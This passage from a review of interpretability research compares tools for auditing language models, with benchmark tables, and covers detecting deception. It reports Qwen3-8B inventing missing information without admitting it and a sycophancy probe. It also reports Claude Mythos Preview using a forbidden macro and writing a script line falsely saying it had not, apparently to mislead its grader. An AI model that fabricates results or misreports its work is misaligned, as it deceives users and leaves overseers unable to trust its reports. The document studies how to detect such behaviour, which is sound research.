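Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $V$ the model's explanation and $W$ the tool's output. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most

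$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

where $I$ is the information that $W$ gives about $Y$ beyond what the auditor has already. If the model has truthfully explained its whole rule, this is zero, so even a perfect tool can't improve the auditor's predictions.

| Added to the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation training | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
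| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The gradient measures how much the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" responds to small changes in each field. Relevance patching, a related method, also scores each field. These two methods improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points when models had no explanation training or had learned a false explanation. The sparse autoencoder, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates activations from intermediate layers into next-token predictions, gave no reliable gain.

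When the auditor had seen three decisions instead of ten, the advantage of relevance patching grew to about 10 points. The advantage was also larger for identifying which fields a rule used. In models without explanation training, relevance patching got 78.4% on a score that penalises both missed and wrong fields, compared with 61.6% for no tool. Accuracy improved less because the auditor also had to work out the cut-off values, such as how much horsepower was enough.

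#### What the tools' scores measure

To see why most tools didn't help, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool gave to the five fields with only two possible values, across 80 car-buying models. They first measured how much of the variance in a tool's scores depended on which field it was scoring. They then measured how much more they could explain by adding the field's value, and finally by adding whether the model's rule used the field.

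| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, latents scored by activity | 10.2% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, latents chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

A field's name and value are part of the task whether or not the rule uses them. If the logit lens gives colour a high score in every model, they may all represent colour, but the auditor can't tell from the scores which ones use it to decide. To predict these decisions, an auditor needs to know what the model uses, and most of these tools mainly show what it represents.

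These results only partly support the aim of explaining what a model uses. Circuit tracing also estimates influence on the output, but it didn't help. The two sparse autoencoder rows use the same dictionary, and choosing latents by their gradient identified the fields in the rule no better than scoring them by activity. So a good way of selecting latents may not help if the dictionary doesn't contain the right ones. Gradients also had the advantage of scoring the fields directly, while the auditor had to infer the fields from descriptions of latents.

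An auditor could also get some of the gain in accuracy just by making better use of the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues wrote a program that searched for decision trees consistent with those decisions, without looking inside the model. On models with false explanations it was 78.5% accurate, almost the same as relevance patching, but on the other models it was about 3 points less accurate. It was also worse at identifying the fields, even though it was designed to search for the right kind of rule.

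An automated researcher then spent about 25 hours testing 78 ways to improve on these results. Its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching. It tried adding sparse autoencoder latents, attention weights and other internal values, but discarded them because they didn't help.

Pando's models are small, their fine-tuning is narrow and their rules involve labelled fields in what amounts to a table. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail in such an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. That is reasonable for audits that try to explain a known behaviour. But gradients are easier to use in Pando than in a search for a hidden goal, because the auditor knows which decision to explain and the rule applies to every input. An auditor has to choose an output to calculate a gradient, and can't tell which one to choose if the goal hasn't yet affected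 any output. Pando therefore supports the use aim for diagnosing visible behaviour, but doesn't test whether either aim can find a dormant goal.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model to have one particular behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, instead looked for odd behaviour in existing models and tested what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that called a function with the values 10 and 2. In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function would return. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't the largest number it could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

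They turned thousands of such experiments into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated how likely the change was to have a large effect on the behaviour. It could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the tested model's activations. None of these tools improved its predictions for either of the two models tested. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for them.

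The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt that would change and the behaviour itself, but rarely identified one as the cause of the other. For changes that made a difference, the NLA's output included the cause in only 0.6% of cases, so Opus had to guess it from which concepts appeared near each other. The tools helped in some cases, but in others they missed the relevant information or misled Opus, which cancelled out the benefit.

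This is evidence against relying on represented content to explain why a model did something. But Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare that approach with any method based on what the model uses. They ruled out steering and patching because someone who can intervene can run the experiment instead of predicting its result. They didn't try gradients, which had helped in Pando and don't require changing the model. An auditor with full access to a model would normally change the prompt and see what happens.

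### Detecting made-up answers

These tools may be better suited to flagging a behaviour, which doesn't require identifying its cause. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether an NLA could detect a simple kind of deception. They used 62 office tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, that Qwen3-8B couldn't complete because a tool it needed was broken. They kept the cases in which the model reliably made up the missing information without admitting it. A judge then checked the NLA's explanations for signs that the information was fake, such as the phrase "mock license records".

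The false-positive rate was about 1% on conversations in which Qwen hadn't made anything up. Averaging activations across the made-up passage improved detection, but extending the average beyond the passage made detection worse. The researchers read activations where they knew the made-up information was, whereas an alarm in real use would have to search the whole conversation. Detection rates also varied a lot between NLAs trained from different random starts.

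Even a 1% false-positive rate can be too high if deception is rare. If one conversation in a thousand contained made-up information and the alarm caught every case, it would still raise about ten false alarms for each real one. Reviewers might accept that many false alarms when they can check each answer against its source.

A linear probe can flag suspect behaviour with less compute. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* describes a probe trained to detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user and then invented other reasons for it. The probe scored 0.77 and the oracle 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5. But the researchers tested the probe on the same examples they had used to train it, so some of its lead may come from memorisation.

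Anthropic's staff used NLAs in a similar way on Claude Mythos Preview before its release. They had told the model to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that run a series of commands, but it used one and added a line to its script saying that it hadn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's explanations described this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task, although the model had written nothing about a grader. These explanations would justify sending the case to a human reviewer, who could confirm from the script that the line was false. Finding out why the model wrote it would take further experiments.
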